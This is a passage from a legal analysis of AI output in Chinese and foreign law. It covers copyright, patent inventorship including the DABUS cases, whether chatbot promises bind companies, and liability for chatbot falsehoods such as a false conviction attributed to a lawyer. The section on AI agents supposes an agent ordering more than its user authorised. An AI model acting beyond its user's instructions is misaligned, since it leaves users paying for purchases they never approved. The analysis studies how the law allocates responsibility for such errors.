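Other proposals would protect AI output without treating the user as its creator. Chen reports that the legal scholar Xu Xiaoben has suggested treating the AI system as the author by a legal fiction, without giving it copyright. Chinese law already separates the legal author from the actual writer when it treats a company as the author of a text that its employees wrote. Chen would consider such a fiction for future systems that need hardly any user input. The developer would then exercise the rights and be liable for infringements.

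This would give control of a picture to a company that may never have seen it. For a similar reason, the judges in Li v Liu refused to treat the developers as authors. The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because a company's will comes from the humans who run it.

A neighbouring right, which protects people who invest in or perform material without being its authors, would avoid the fiction. In China, for example, a publisher has a ten-year right in the typographical layout of a book. A similar right in AI output could be short and limited to outright copying, and nobody would have to prove originality. Ukraine has had a special right of this kind since 2023, lasting 25 years. But such a right would cover both a picture made in ten seconds and one made in a week, and the objection to unnecessary incentives would apply fully.

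### The American cases

The Office received more than 10,000 comments for its 2025 report, about half of them on whether AI output can be copyrighted. It concluded that existing law was adequate. Copyright protects what a human author contributes, including the author's own drawing or text if it remains visible in the output, and any creative changes or arrangements the author makes afterwards. Prompts alone do not give the user enough control to count as the author of the output. The Office decides case by case, and in January 2025 it registered a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because its maker had creatively selected and arranged the AI-generated parts.

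In the best-known American case, which did not test the rule on prompts, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The federal appeal court in Washington ruled against him in 2025. It noted that copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, provisions that make sense only for a human being. On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). It could still consider human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

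Jason Allen's case is closer to Li's. In 2022 Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at a state fair. He says he entered at least 624 prompts before editing the result in Photoshop and enlarging it with other software. The Office accepted that his edits added creative authorship and was willing to register them if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney image. Allen refused, the Office rejected the application, and he sued in Colorado.

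He argues that he used Midjourney as others use a camera. The Office answers that effort does not count, because American law protects the result of creative choices, not hard work. It also counts the 624 prompts against him, reasoning that a person who controlled the picture would not have needed so many attempts. That inference goes too far, because a painter may rework a face fifty times and still be its author. The number of attempts shows little without evidence of what changed between them.

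The court has to decide the case on the Office's record, so the judge cannot examine Allen's prompts, which Allen never gave the Office. The court also asks mainly whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful. A ruling for the Office could therefore leave open whether a user with better documentation might succeed. The latest event in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* is the government's January 2026 request that the court uphold the refusal.

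### Britain and the European Union

Since 1988, when a computer-generated work has no human author, British law has treated the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation" of the work as its author. Protection lasts 50 years. The law does not specify who that person is. In a 2006 case about the images in a video game, the High Court chose the game's designer over the player. With an image generator, the developer makes the arrangements for the system and the user makes them for the individual picture, so both have a plausible claim.

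The rule also fits badly with the test of originality that Britain took over from EU law, which requires the author's own intellectual creation. A work with no human author can hardly meet that test. The British government decided in 2022 to keep the rule, then reopened the question in December 2024 by asking whether to keep, clarify or abolish the rule.

EU law has no similar provision. The Court of Justice requires free and creative choices that express the author's personality, and in two furniture cases in December 2025 it held that those choices must be visible in the object itself. The author's intentions may be relevant but are not decisive. Records of the creative process would therefore help AI users only if they explain something a judge can see in the picture.

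In 2023, a Prague court decided a case about a simple AI image of hands signing a contract. The claimant had generated it with DALL-E, and a law firm had copied it from his website. He lost because he had no proof of authorship beyond his own statement, and because the court did not regard the image as a person's creative work. Chinese claimants have since lost for lack of records too, but the Chinese judges left open the possibility that better evidence would have been enough.

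### Where China and the United States part

Neither China nor the United States accepts a machine as an author. Both let people claim their own edits, and the Shanghai ruling that a list of prompt terms expresses only ideas is close to the American position. They differ on whether prompting, adjusting settings and selecting can together make someone the author of an AI-generated image. The Beijing court held that they can, while the US Copyright Office has concluded that they cannot with the tools it has examined, however many times the user tries.

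Li did not repaint any part of his picture, so the Office would probably have found very little to register. Lin Chen, who reworked his half-heart image in photo-editing software, could probably have registered those changes but not the underlying output. The Changshu court held that he had copyright in the whole picture.

Later Chinese rulings have brought outcomes closer to those in the United States without adopting the American reasoning. Feng and Zhou lost because they could not prove what they had done. In the United States, complete records of the same prompts would not have helped them unless the records also showed that they had changed or arranged the output themselves.

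Procedure reinforces the difference. American copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an American work must apply for registration before suing, so the Office examines many claims before a judge does. In China the user can go straight to court, where a judge first considers the picture in a dispute with someone who has copied it. A defendant who has plainly copied someone else's picture may get less sympathy than an applicant for registration.

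### Inventors in China

Patents protect technical solutions, such as a new drug or a better battery, for a limited time in return for publication. A patent may belong to someone other than the inventor, often an employer. The regulations to China's Patent Law define an inventor as a person who makes a creative contribution to the essential features of the invention. People who only organise the work, provide equipment or help with routine tasks do not qualify.

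In December 2024 the patent office applied this definition to AI in *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）* (2024), its trial guidelines for AI-related applications. Each inventor must be a natural person, and applicants may not name an AI system as an inventor. This is again because only a civil subject can hold the rights involved, in this case the rights to credit and income.

The guidelines distinguish inventions that people make with AI from inventions that AI generates without a substantive human contribution. A researcher who uses AI to identify a binding site on a protein, and eventually arrives at a new drug compound, can be its inventor. The example of a purely AI-generated invention is a food container, which looks like a reference to Thaler's patent applications. The AI system cannot be the container's inventor, and neither can a person who contributed nothing creative. This probably means that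 nobody can properly obtain the patent.

Under the 2026 Opinions, anyone who completes an invention with AI must meet the same test, a creative contribution to the essential features (People's Court Daily, *以人为本智能向善*, 2026). Using AI therefore does not disqualify a person as an inventor. The Opinions do not specify how much the person must do, and ip fray's *China’s top court reinforces human-inventor rule* predicts litigation over that.

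A chemist might ask a model for a battery additive, and tests might show that one of its two hundred candidates works. She has a good claim to be the inventor if she had narrowed the search because she understood why earlier additives failed. Her claim is much weaker if she entered only the problem and a laboratory ran standard tests on the whole list, since setting a goal and carrying out routine tests do not normally make someone an inventor.

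Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025), in *AIGC對發明人認定標準的挑戰與應對*, expect cases of the weaker kind to become more common as models do more of the creative work. They would keep human contribution at the core of the test but require less of it, so that the law can still find a human inventor. They would also assume a more capable "person skilled in the art", the imaginary expert whom examiners use to judge whether an invention is obvious. It would be easier to qualify as an inventor but harder to get a patent, because the expert would have good AI tools too. It is doubtful that the second change would fully offset the first, since examiners would have to estimate what such tools could readily produce at the time of the application.

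### The DABUS applications

Thaler also tested patent law. His system DABUS combines two neural networks. As he and his supporters describe it, one network disturbs its own learned connections to produce new variations, and the other rates how new and useful they are. Thaler attributed two inventions to it, a food container with a fractal surface and a light whose flashing attracts attention in emergencies. From 2018 he applied for patents in Britain and at the European Patent Office, then in many other places, naming DABUS as the inventor and claiming the rights himself as its owner.

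*人工智能与发明人资格* (2026), a survey by the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, follows the applications around the world. In several places Thaler later named himself as the inventor, and the results of those attempts varied much more.

| Place | DABUS as inventor | Thaler as inventor |
|---|---|---|
| China | Patent office confirmed its refusal in January 2024; Thaler's lawsuit is pending | He named only DABUS |
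| United States | Federal appeal court ruled against him in 2022; Supreme Court declined the case in 2023 | The courts did not consider it |
| Britain | Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023 | Patent office refused because its files showed that he did not believe he was the inventor; High Court agreed in 2025 |
| European Patent Office | Board of Appeal ruled against him in December 2021 | Another board rejected wording that also credited DABUS, and rejected a plain use of his name as too late, in February 2026 |
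| Germany | Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that only a natural person can be an inventor | Courts accepted his name with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court ruled against him in June 2025 | The same court accepted him as inventor |

The Chinese, American and British decisions refused to recognise DABUS as an inventor for similar reasons. The Chinese panel held that the purpose of naming an inventor is to make clear who holds the rights, and that an inventor must be a civil subject and a natural person. The American statute calls the inventor an "individual", which the appeal court read as a human being. The British Supreme Court also held that owning a machine does not give the owner a right to patents on what it produces. Thaler's challenge in China is before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, according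 to ip fray.

Two early decisions, by contrast, allowed an AI system to be an inventor. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in July 2021, without examining the substance of the application. That year a single Australian judge held that "inventor" could describe a machine, much as the name of any occupation might. A larger bench of the same court unanimously reversed the decision in 2022, and Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

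### Why patent law converges

Patent systems leave little room for AI inventors because the right to a patent starts with the inventor, who can transfer it to an employer or a buyer. An AI system holds no rights, so an applicant who names one as the inventor cannot obtain the right to a patent from it. Since 1934 the main international patent treaty, the Paris Convention, has also given inventors the right to be named in the patent. The treaty leaves each country to define "inventor", but a right to be named assumes an inventor who can exercise it.

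Patent law also has less need to trace each detail to a person. Someone who works out that a particular compound will stop a battery overheating has made the kind of contribution that patents reward, even if software drew the molecule and planned the tests. Copyright does not protect ideas, so someone who writes a prompt has a weaker claim to authorship. Patent examiners also compare an invention with earlier technology regardless of who or what devised it. The European Board of Appeal accepted that how an invention came about is irrelevant to whether it can be patented, although the application must still name a person with legal capacity as the inventor.

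The agreement comes partly from how Thaler framed his case. He insisted that DABUS had invented everything, so offices could refuse him on the meaning of the word "inventor" without weighing any human contribution. The Swiss court did weigh his contribution, and it set a low threshold. Thaler qualified as the inventor because he had trained and used DABUS, recognised that its output was a patentable invention and applied to protect it. Under the Chinese wording, a court would have to decide whether those acts made a creative contribution to the essential features of a food container, and recognising a good result probably does not.

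German law is harder to classify. The Federal Court of Justice requires a human contribution that substantially influenced the overall result. The legal scholar Daria Kim objects that the court never examined whether Thaler had made one, so the requirement is mostly formal. Her criticism would apply to any office that accepts the named inventor's word, and patent offices seldom investigate who invented something. The question usually comes up later, when a competitor or former colleague challenges the patent.

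## Whether a chatbot's promise binds anyone

In contract cases, people usually want to disown a machine's output, whereas in copyright and patent cases they claim it as their own. A company's chatbot may have offered a customer money, or a shopper's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) may have bought the wrong thing. A court then has to decide whether the offer or order counts as the company's or the shopper's.

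### Liang's claim for 9,999 yuan

Liang, the claimant in the Hangzhou case, registered with the chatbot in March 2025 after accepting its user agreement. The chatbot was a general-purpose service that the company ran on its own language model. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, the chatbot offered the 100,000 yuan as a way to resolve his complaint about the campus information. Liang then pasted in admissions information from the university's own website, and the chatbot generated a reply acknowledging the error and suggesting that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

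Liang sued for less than a tenth of the promised sum. He argued that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply, that he had spent money checking it, and that the company had promised compensation. The company replied that the words were not a declaration of intent because a model had generated them, that it had taken proper care, and that Liang had lost nothing.

The court almost certainly dismissed the claim in December 2025, the date given in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a case note by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The note cites an announcement of 29 December in which the court reported that the judgment had taken effect. A Chinese trial judgment normally takes effect only after the parties have had 15 days to appeal, so they must have received this one by the middle of the month. Ivy Liang, a lawyer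 at Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026. The court had not published the full text by February 2026, and outsiders know the reasoning only from summaries.

### The court's reasons, and a shop's refund rule

The court held that the chatbot could not make a promise of its own because it is not a civil subject. Liang would have gained little from the opposite result, since a chatbot could not have paid him. The more important question was whether the company had made a promise through the chatbot, and the judges gave several reasons why it had not.

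These reasons are easier to assess in a more ordinary dispute. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a clothing shop's website how long she has to return a coat, and it answers sixty days. She buys the coat. The shop's real limit is thirty days, and the shop refuses when she tries to return the coat on the fortieth day.

The Hangzhou judges reasoned that the chatbot could not be the company's agent, representative or messenger, again because it is not a civil subject. An agent makes declarations in someone else's name, a company's legal representative acts as the company, and a messenger delivers a declaration that someone else has made. The reasoning is convincing for agents and representatives, who make decisions, but weaker for messengers, since a letter can deliver a declaration without being a civil subject.

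If the court's reasoning ended there, a shop could also escape its staff's mistakes by replacing them with a less reliable program. If a human assistant had typed "sixty days", Article 170 of the Civil Code would probably have bound the shop, because employees bind their employer when they act within their job, and the employer cannot invoke internal limits against a customer who did not know about them. Article 170 covers only people, so a customer who got the same answer from a program cannot rely on it.

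The judges considered whether the company had used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intention, but found no sign of that. According to CTILS, there was no evidence that the company had programmed in any specific intention to pay compensation. This is clearly right on Liang's facts, because nobody at the company had decided to pay users for wrong answers.

Whether the shop is bound depends on how narrowly a court describes its intention. The shop never meant to offer sixty days, but it did mean to tell customers its refund terms through the chatbot. If only a specific, preset intention counts, the shop is bound only when the chatbot repeats the real rule, and then the customer has nothing to complain about. Article 147 of the Civil Code already lets a party that acted under a serious misunderstanding ask a court to cancel the transaction, normally within 90 days of discovering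 the mistake. The declaration stands until the court cancels the transaction. Applying this rule would fit this case better than finding that the shop had declared nothing, because the shop would have to act quickly and explain its mistake.

The judges also found that neither common understanding nor business practice entitled Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise. Xiao Wan, a judge at the court, wrote in a comment on the case that the public should treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, not as an authority. That is sensible advice for someone asking a general chatbot about a university that has no connection to it, and hardly anyone would expect a free service to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer. The customer is in a stronger position because she asked the shop about its own terms and bought the coat after reading the answer. She could also reasonably have believed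 a period of sixty days, though not one of sixty years.

The last reason was that the company had given no outward sign that it was willing to be bound by the model's output. Cheng Xiao, the Tsinghua professor, noted that the judges took account of the user agreement on this point. A shop that places a chatbot beside the payment button under the words "ask us about returns" has arguably given such a sign. If the shop also displays a notice that AI answers can be wrong, the notice should carry some weight but should not decide the case, because Article 497 of the Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably reduce a business's liability or restrict the customer's main rights.

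Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a security guard whose chatbot offered to sign his poetry with its company for 100,000 yuan and proposed a signing date. The deal never happened. A company might plausibly buy poems, so the offer was less absurd than the one Liang received. The guard would probably still lose under the Hangzhou reasoning, because companies don't usually acquire manuscripts through a general chatbot, and a future signing date suggests that the contract had yet to be made.

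A customer who cannot prove a promise may still have a claim for being misled. Article 500 of the Civil Code makes a party pay for losses it causes by acting against good faith while making a contract. A Chinese court would have to decide whether an unintentional error by the shop's chatbot is enough for liability. In Canada, a passenger won on a similar basis.

### The airline that answered for its chatbot

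Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline had reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and according to its chatbot, passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions, applied for the reduction within a week, and then corresponded with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

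Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He regarded the chatbot as part of the website and saw no difference between its answers and the text of a fixed page. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website more trustworthy than another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, which covered 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

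Denying a chatbot legal status can help either the customer or the company. Rivers and the Hangzhou judges both started from the view that a chatbot has no legal status of its own. Rivers concluded that the airline was therefore responsible for its chatbot, while the Hangzhou judges concluded that the chatbot could not act as the company's agent, which helped the company.

The results themselves are compatible. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, not a promise of a refund. That tort requires a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Moffatt had bought tickets because of the chatbot's answer and could show what the mistake had cost. Liang could not prove any loss, and the Hangzhou court separately found that the company had taken reasonable care, so he would probably have lost in British Columbia too.

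The decisions do differ on whether generated text is the company's own. Rivers assumed that everything on the airline's website was, while the Hangzhou judges looked for a further connection between the company and the words. The technology may explain part of the difference. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. If it was a scripted program, someone had written the wrong answer in advance, and even the Hangzhou judges might have considered it a preset message.

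Moffatt's case has been cited far more widely than its standing would suggest. Steve Hedley, a law professor in Ireland, wrote to other legal academics that it was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). An Air Canada employee who was not a lawyer presented the airline's case and relied on contract terms without producing them. With better evidence, the airline might have had a defence.

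### When two programs make the contract

Unlike the two chatbot cases, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, involved a contract made without people. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that set prices from those on other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to the outside prices. B2C2, a trading company, had its own program on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that it could keep running if there were too few orders to calculate a price from.

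On 19 April Quoine's software closed out the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed ether. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

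The court readily found that contracts existed. It compared the programs to an automatic ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by setting it up to take money. Quoine argued that the contracts were void or open to cancellation because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 could not fairly profit from it. The law of mistake depends on what the other side knew, and nobody at B2C2 had known about these trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, had in mind when he set the fallback price. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that.

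The majority also counted knowledge gained after programming, up to the time of the contract, if the person running the program learned of a mistake and left the program on to take advantage of it. They found no such knowledge or exploitation at B2C2, and they saw the customers' mistake as one about the circumstances, not about a term of the contracts. B2C2 won on breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this took too little account of what any human trader would have seen at once. B2C2's staff understood the next morning that something had gone badly wrong and wrote to Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades because the mistake was fundamental, nobody else had relied on them and they were easy to reverse. His approach gives less certainty to traders, who may have made further deals within seconds, but it deals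 better with errors that no programmer could foresee, which AI systems are likely to produce.

The majority limited their approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. B2C2's program was one, so Boonen's choices determined what it would do. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its developers cannot list in advance the deals it might accept. Their state of mind is therefore weak evidence about a particular contract. What people learn while the system is running is more useful. If the customer in the coat example discovered that the shop's chatbot was offering coats for one yuan and ordered forty, a court would not need to study the program to know that she was exploiting a mistake.

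### AI agents that buy and book

In a February 2026 promotion, users of the Chinese AI system Qwen could tell it to order milk tea for them, the newspaper Global Times reported. Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, covers such orders. Under it, a party that uses an automated information system to make or perform a contract is bound by the result. The wording covers both buyers and sellers, and it does not distinguish programs that follow fixed rules from those that do not.

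Neither summary of Liang's case mentions Article 48, which probably would not have helped him because the company had not set up its chatbot to make contracts. Article 48 fits the coat example better. If the chatbot also takes orders, its sixty-day answer is part of the exchange through which the shop sold the coat, and the customer has a good argument that the shop must honour it.

Article 48 leaves open what happens when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose a user asks for one milk tea and the agent orders twenty. If a human assistant had done this, the law of agency would ask whether the tea shop had reason to think the assistant had authority. An AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense, so Article 48 is the more natural rule, and it favours the shop. An order for twenty cups looks like any office order. The user also cannot return the tea, because the seven-day right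 to return online purchases does not cover perishable goods.

The Implementation Opinions on AI agents, the main official document on the subject, do not settle this either. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them on 8 May 2026 with the economic planning commission and the industry ministry (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)). They are government policy, separate from the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions. An official of the regulator named agents acting beyond their authority as one of the risks that prompted them (the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026)).

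Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the policy, which calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what an agent decides and the final say over it, and agents must stay within what users have authorised. The regulators want agents to help with online shopping, bills and reservations, and they encourage companies to write user agreements that define each side's rights and responsibilities. They do not specify which purchases belong in which category, or who must pay for an unauthorised purchase.

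A user's final say over an agent does not obviously include a right to cancel a contract it made with a shop. The May document is addressed to those who build and supply agents, and the shop may not know that it is dealing with one. The document is more likely to matter in a later dispute between the user and the provider. If the provider let an agent spend money without asking, the user can cite the document as evidence of what a careful provider would have done. It also proposes traceable records of agents' behaviour in important uses, which would help prove what the user had authorised.

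### The United Nations model

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template that states can copy into their own statutes, and it binds nobody by itself. The guide published with it describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own (UNCITRAL, 2025).

Under Article 5 of the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide lists factors for identifying that person: who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the type of contract and the usual practice in the trade. The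 person need not have known about the individual transaction. For the milk tea, this would normally be the person who wanted to drink it, not the company that supplied the agent. That person may still have a claim against the supplier, but the Model Law leaves that question to other rules.

The phrase "for that purpose" would have helped the company in Liang's case. The company used its chatbot to answer questions, not to offer compensation, so the promise might not count as the company's act. The shop in the coat example used its chatbot to explain refund terms, so the sixty-day answer would probably count as the shop's.

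States that want more protection against surprises can add the optional Article 8. It stops the other side from relying on an automated action if the party it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it, and the other side knew or should have known that this party did not expect it. If the agent ordered a thousand cups of milk tea for one person's home address, the tea shop should have suspected an error, and the user could refuse to pay. An order for twenty cups would give the shop no reason for suspicion.

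The first condition may be a problem with AI systems. Everyone who uses a language model has seen warnings that it makes mistakes, so a court could hold that the shop should have expected a wrong answer about refunds. That seems fair to a customer who believed the answer. But the same reasoning could protect a customer who knew it was wrong, because she can rely on the answer unless both conditions hold. Under the guide, the condition applies to the particular action, not to errors in general, which reduces this risk. Article 8 also leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place, so a Chinese court could still apply Article 147 of the Civil Code.

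L. H. Scholz, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, argues that a user's vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. "Order me a milk tea" is specific enough for most purposes, but "sort out my holiday" could lead to almost any purchase. The argument is weak against the seller, because a hotel receives a name, dates and a payment and cannot see how vague the instruction was. If vague instructions made bookings void, hotels could not safely accept any order that might have come from an AI agent. The argument is stronger against the agent's provider, which designed it and could have made it ask the user before spending 40,000 yuan.

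Businesses that trade with each other regularly can settle much of this in advance, as the Model Law encourages. Quoine claimed a right to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the Singapore judges found no such term in its contract with B2C2. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for such dealings at the European Law Institute, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The institute adopted separate model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. A person ordering tea through an AI agent cannot negotiate clauses with the shop, and accepts whatever user agreement the agent's provider has written.

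## Who answers for false statements by AI

A chatbot's output can do harm even when it contains no promise, for example by giving a patient the wrong dose of a medicine or falsely linking someone to a crime. The injured person cannot sue the chatbot, because it is not a civil subject, and has to sue the company that runs it or the user who spread the text. Whether the claimant must prove fault depends largely on whether generative AI counts as a service, which is subject to fault liability, or a product, which is subject to strict liability.

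### Service or product

In Liang's case, in which a chatbot had generated false information about a university campus, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product. According to CTILS's summary, the judges first found that it met the definition of a service in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, the 2023 regulation on chatbots and similar public tools. They added that generative AI lacks the standardised, stable and inspectable quality of a product under the Product Quality Law. They also feared that strict liability would overburden providers and slow innovation, contrary to existing AI policy.

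The regulation is weak support because its drafters were deciding how to supervise these companies, not who should compensate an injured person. The argument about quality is stronger, since an inspector can test a rice cooker against a fixed standard, while a chatbot receives questions on every subject and may answer the same one differently each time. But this is true of the answers more than the software, which is the same for every user and has an error rate that developers routinely measure. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), a Chinese article on reforming product liability, argues that a product need not be tangible, that AI-generated information can be one, and that lawyers should separate products from services type by type.

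Liang would probably have lost either way. Product liability compensates people for harm, and he proved none. The Product Quality Law also defines a defect mainly as an unreasonable danger to people or property, and a wrong answer about a campus hardly fits that definition. The classification will matter more when someone falls ill after taking a dose that a chatbot recommended.

### The care a provider owes

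After choosing fault liability, the Hangzhou judges had to decide what care a provider must take. They described the duty of care as a "dynamically adjustable framework", so the precautions a court expects can change with the technology and its use. They then examined the company's conduct in three areas.

Providers must strictly review toxic, harmful and illegal content. For content that is merely inaccurate, the 2023 regulation requires effective measures to improve accuracy, not accurate results. A general chatbot receives unpredictable questions in every field, and the judges thought it was not technically feasible for the company to check every answer before it appeared.

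Providers must also tell users, where they will see it, that AI generates the content and that it may be wrong. When a user asks a professional question that affects personal safety or property, the provider must add a clear warning at the right moment. The company in Liang's case had notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in prominent places on the screen.

The third duty is to use the industry's standard techniques for accuracy, so that the system is at least as reliable as the market average. The company showed that it had completed the required security filing and assessment and had installed several layers of safeguards. The average is a modest target, because a company that neglects a cheap precaution can still meet it if every other company neglects that precaution too. An American appeal court rejected the defence of following industry practice in 1932, when it held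 tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although few of their competitors carried them. The flexible framework would let a Chinese court take the same view.

The judges would require providers of services that deal with life, safety or mental health, such as medical advice, counselling and emotional companionship, to meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users. Liang had asked an ordinary question, so the court did not have to specify these steps. According to the CTILS note, it is an open question what extra safeguards the law requires for children, elderly people and users in poor mental health.

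### A lawyer and a false conviction

According to Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found in 2024 that Baidu's search box and related searches suggested questions about his sentence, the sums involved in his case and his release date. He had never had a criminal case. On 30 September he searched for how many years he had received. Baidu's "AI smart answer" feature replied that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe beside the answer. For a similar query, the same feature had correctly described him as a practising lawyer and treated the word "release" as a probable mistake.

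Li sued Baidu for deletion, a public apology and more than 450,000 yuan (about 63,000 US dollars) for lost earnings, lost business and distress. He wanted the apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026).

Baidu argued that it was a neutral supplier of technology and could not have foreseen a hallucination, which is false output that a model presents as fact. On appeal it said that its model was poor at telling namesakes apart and had matched Li's public photograph to a page about someone else with the same name. It also blamed the search terms, in which "how many years" and Li's name counted for more than "lawyer". Li replied that Baidu had suggested the question and he had clicked on it.

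The trial court, in Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area, held that Baidu had injured Li's reputation. The photograph showed that the text was about Li, the text was false and seriously damaging, and the page was public. The judges found Baidu at fault because it had used AI to combine the words with the picture. They rejected Li's claim over the search suggestions.

Baidu appealed, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in 2026. *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), an account that originated with People's Court Daily, explains the ruling by distinguishing a traditional search engine, which gathers information that others have published, from the AI feature, which produces content. A company that processes information and publishes the result therefore has a heavier duty to review it and control the risks.

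The judges ordered Baidu only to apologise to Li in writing, because it had already removed the false answer. They awarded no money because Li had not produced evidence of his losses. Baidu missed the ten-day deadline and apologised only after Li applied for compulsory enforcement. It has also asked for a retrial, and as of late September 2026 Li did not know whether the court would grant one.

The published accounts disagree about where the conviction came from. People's Court Daily reported that the AI had made up the sentence and that no such judgment existed. Red Star News described a screenshot in which the answer linked to a criminal judgment bearing Li's name and the word "explosion", which supports Baidu's explanation that the judgment concerned a namesake. If Baidu was right, the error was easier to prevent than a pure invention, because the company could have shown a photograph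 only when the source identified the person in it.

### Why Li won and Liang lost

Neither man received any money, so the outcomes are more similar than they seem. But only one court found the provider at fault, mostly because the facts of the two cases differed.

Warnings protected the company from Liang's claim because he read them himself. They could do little to protect Li, because other users might believe the answer. A notice that AI makes mistakes may lead a reader to doubt the reported conviction, but a prospective client may still choose another lawyer.

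The two men also claimed different kinds of harm. The Civil Code protects reputation as a right, and a court can order an apology without proof of financial loss. Liang sought compensation for a loss he could not prove.

The risk was also easier to identify in Li's case. No company can check every answer about every university, but a program can detect a real person's name next to a criminal conviction and withhold the answer until it finds reliable support. Xu Minchuan of Southeast University argued in People's Court Daily that the court had based fault on the provider's control over the content. He thought providers should foresee danger in subjects such as criminal records and build in filters, fact-checking and quick correction. Legal Daily summarised proposals from scholars who would require a system to consult authoritative databases or several independent sources before linking anyone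 to a crime.

The Nanjing judges concluded that the false answer must have lowered Li's standing because the page was public. This step in their reasoning is less secure, since the accounts mention no one but Li who saw the answer, and an AI feature can generate a different answer for the next person. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei (2025) argues that false output usually has limited reach because it arises in an exchange between one user and a machine. He concludes that damages against providers should be low and should not normally cover mental distress.

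Xu Wei also thinks an apology is an unsuitable remedy. He proposes that the provider send a correction to the users who saw the false content, or publish one on a dedicated page. Such a correction would have suited Li better than a private letter, because it would have reached the people whose opinion of him mattered.

### The user who publishes the text

Li's case concerned a provider that displayed its own system's output. When a user publishes the output, the user may be liable instead. The Beijing Internet Court described such a case in *AI生成不是免责事由* (March 2026), after the judgment had taken effect.

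After a well-known livestream host died, the defendant asked an AI tool for a voice-over script about the death that would encourage people to look after their health. He then asked it to add material from online reports. The tool searched several platforms and revised the script, and he recorded it unchanged. In the video, he said that the host had streamed 15 hours a day and that the host's team had pressed him to keep working when doctors told him to rest. The host's management agency sued for 30,000 yuan.

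The defendant submitted a screen recording to prove that AI had written the script from published articles. The judges accepted that he had used AI but held that he should have verified the claims before publishing them. He had not named his sources or checked whether they were reliable, and he could not prove that the claims were true. Viewers had already criticised the agency in the comments. The court ordered a public apology and an unspecified sum in damages.

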